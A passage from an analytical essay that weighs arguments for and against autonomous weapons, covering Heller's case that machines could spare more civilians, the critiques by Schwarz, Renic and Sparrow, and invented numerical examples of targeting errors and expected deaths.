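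Heller also thinks that compassion saves few civilians, because it cannot stop soldiers from killing civilians they mistake for combatants. He cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. CNA's estimate for Afghanistan is lower, at about half. The Uruzgan strike, which killed civilians who had been mistaken for insurgents, supports his argument.

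Heller's other evidence is weaker. He cites a count of 20 places where armed groups or governments were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and infers that soldiers kill civilians on purpose far more often than they spare them out of compassion. But leaders often order such killings, and they could give the same orders to a machine. Heller replies that designers could make a weapon that refuses to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whoever gives the order, but a government planning a massacre would not buy that weapon.

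Heller also cites a figure from Vietnam that about 90 per cent of soldiers shot at the enemy in combat. This is weak evidence about mercy either way, because a soldier who does not fire may be pinned down, and one who does may aim to miss. Heller is right that pity is irrelevant to someone firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away. His claim that drone operators see little more than smudges is less convincing, because British Reaper crews described watching men play with their children.

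He favours what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls meaningful human certification over human control during an attack. Before the fighting starts, people choose lawful targets and check that the weapon can attack them at least as well as soldiers could. They have time to think slowly, which makes bias less likely. Minab casts doubt on this proposal, because analysts had years to correct the school's entry and did not.

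### An idealised machine

Two years later, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic responded to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025). They accept that humans are flawed but accuse him of comparing humans with an ideal machine. They also trace some of his evidence to the companies selling the technology. One firm claimed 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects. Another claimed in a promotional video that its scanner could identify weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty, but it had designed the scanner to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

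Even if that figure held up in a war, most of the people the scanner flagged could be unarmed. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time about armed and unarmed people alike, and that 20 of the 2,000 people in a market carry guns. It would flag 19 of the 20, but also 99 of the 1,980 unarmed people, so 84 per cent of the 118 people flagged would have no gun. A human guard would face the same difficulty, so the comparison still depends on how often guards make mistakes under the same conditions.

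Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will behave better than soldiers "an article of faith". They are persuasive about the machines that existed when Heller wrote, and Maven's poor accuracy compared with human analysts supports them. But Heller was making a prediction, and object recognition may improve enough to prove him right. Schwarz and Renic also describe operators already using these systems to approve as many as 80 targets in an hour. That is evidence against hurried human approval as much as against machines, and Heller could cite it too.

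Heller (2025) replied to them and to a third critic in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. The exchange began with a dispute about evidence, and only tests comparing particular weapons with particular soldiers could settle that dispute.

### Victims out of sight

Another argument against intuition is that people respond most strongly to those they can see or easily imagine. The people who will die if a target survives are usually elsewhere and unidentified, but their deaths matter just as much. Someone who follows intuition will therefore call off some strikes that would have saved more people than they killed. Truman's horror at the atomic bomb did not extend to firebombing, and sparing Kyoto put Nagasaki in danger.

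Suppose the colonel can see that bombing the radio house will kill seven people. Her intelligence staff say there is a one in three chance that the group will use the radios to direct an attack that kills thirty. The expected loss from sparing the house is ten lives, so a simple count favours bombing it.

The best argument for sparing the house is that the seven deaths from a strike are nearly certain, while the thirty it is meant to prevent are a forecast, often made by people who want the strike. If the true chance of those thirty deaths is one in ten, sparing the house leads to three expected deaths, fewer than the seven from striking it. The expected deaths are equal at a chance of about 23 per cent, and few intelligence staffs can tell 23 per cent from 33. It is reasonable to give less weight to a death because it is less likely, but not because it will happen out of sight. People intuitively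 discount deaths for both reasons at once, and may be unable to separate the two.

This bias can also work against mercy. A crew may be unable to see the civilians inside a house but able to hear a soldier under fire over the radio. Intuition may then lead the crew to protect the soldier, forget the civilians, and fail to halt a strike that should have been called off.

### Refusals that nobody can explain

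Armed forces learn by reviewing decisions, which requires knowing the reasons for them. A person acting on moral intuition may be able to give no reason except a feeling that the strike was wrong. Her superiors then cannot tell whether she was wise, timid or prejudiced, and they cannot teach others to judge as she did. This objection is stronger against Shany and Shereshevsky because they value refusals that nobody can explain.

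Part of the answer is to let people stop first and explain later, as the acting sergeant did in the backpack case. Josh's crew said only that "the tiny details weren't right", but a reviewer with the video could look for them. Reviewers can also study a pattern of decisions even if no single decision has been explained. Suppose an officer halts 8 of 40 strikes in one district and 1 of 40 in a similar district whose people have a different religion. Her superiors should ask why, even if she cannot account for any of the nine halts.

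Demanding a reason at the time could make the record worse, since people may do as the colonel did and log "estimate exceeded". Wilson points out that software can be just as hard to review. An unexplained recommendation to strike is more dangerous than an unexplained refusal, because crews can usually return to a house they have spared. An unexplained refusal is hardest to defend when the target is a man like bin Laden, whom they may not get another chance to strike.

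### Had the person simply noticed something?

Many apparent acts of mercy may have resulted from good observation. If so, the person refused to strike because she had seen a fact that others had missed, and anyone who saw it would have agreed with her. This matters to the argument about automation because better sensors might eventually detect the fact too.

Orwell's story mostly passes the test. He had no doubt that the running man was an enemy, the man's trousers had no legal significance, and more information would not have changed Orwell's mind. But he admitted that he was a poor shot, unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, and said that the trousers were only part of the reason he didn't shoot. Scharre's account of the girl with the goats is a clearer example.

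The cases of the toddler in the backpack and of Nick Ellison in Kirkuk would not support relying on human intuition if machines could perceive as much as people do, because each depended on something that one person noticed. Wilson could still cite both cases, since she thinks that emotion helps people notice such things, but her argument would then hold only as long as machines are worse at noticing them. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument does not depend on machines being worse at this, because Orwell would have spared the man even with all the facts in front of him.

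Heller's favourite example, which he also took from Walzer, comes from Anzio in Italy during the Second World War. British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring day, unaware that he was exposed. After some debate they scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant said they should have killed him, because his friends would now learn exactly where the British trenches were.

In this case the man who objected to mercy had noticed the fact, and the merciful soldiers had apparently missed it. But they gave away their position by scaring the German, who would have had nothing to report if they had left him alone. The example is therefore better evidence against sparing someone carelessly than against sparing him at all. Heller adds that the German may later have executed prisoners or murdered Jews, but nobody knows what he did.

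The massacres in Heller's count are a stronger example for his side. Soldiers who deliberately kill civilians often know exactly who their victims are, and whatever moral intuition they had did not stop them.

### Where counting would help

Much of this dispute depends on whether people err more often towards mercy or towards killing. An invented example shows how finely balanced the answer could be. Of 1,000 planned strikes, 950 are lawful and would kill an average of one civilian each, while the other 50 are unlawful and would kill ten each. A machine that followed the law perfectly would carry out only the lawful strikes, killing 950 civilians.

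An officer who declines a tenth of the lawful strikes spares 95 of the civilians they would have killed. If she mistakenly approves ten of the unlawful strikes, they kill 100 others, so 955 civilians die and the machine does slightly better. If she approves only five, 905 die and she does better. The example leaves out anyone killed later by the targets she spared, which would count against her.

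Nobody has measured these rates in war. The robot experiments suggest some bias towards mercy, while the record of massacres suggests the opposite. Both could be right, because a student at a screen is in a very different situation from an infantryman who has just lost a friend. A useful study would measure the rates separately for each kind of job and compare them with those of a real machine.

### If fewer people died

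Some philosophers would object to autonomous weapons even if a study found that they killed fewer civilians. Robert Sparrow has argued that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for the enemy soldiers they kill, or even shows disrespect, and that accepted weapons do not have this fault. *Robots and Respect* (2016) replies to Sparrow and disputes this distinction. A gunner firing from behind a ridge is a difficult case for Sparrow, because the gunner never learns who is under his shells, and it is hard to see what respect he shows them that a machine would not.

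Schwarz and Renic think that killing requires someone who understands what a death means. Heller answers that autonomous weapons carry out rules that people chose and decide nothing themselves, so a person has still decided to kill. Schwarz and Renic reply that someone who sets the rules cannot know exactly whom the weapon will attack, and that this differs from deciding to kill a particular person at a particular moment. They are right about the difference, but whether it justifies extra deaths is a moral question that cannot be answered with casualty figures.

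However, the figures can show how many more civilians would die if a principle were followed. Many people might prefer officers who killed 100 civilians in a campaign to machines that would have killed 99, but far fewer would if the machines would have killed ten. Anyone who changes sides between those two cases thinks that human choice is worth some additional deaths, but only up to a limit. Shany and Shereshevsky take this position but do not say where the limit is. Heller objects to any principle that would forbid the weapons even if they reduced civilian deaths.

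Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that they could make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their own soldiers would die. He adds that fewer civilian deaths would have the same effect. If machines killed 10 per cent fewer civilians in each war but countries fought 20 per cent more wars of the same size, total civilian deaths would rise by 8 per cent.
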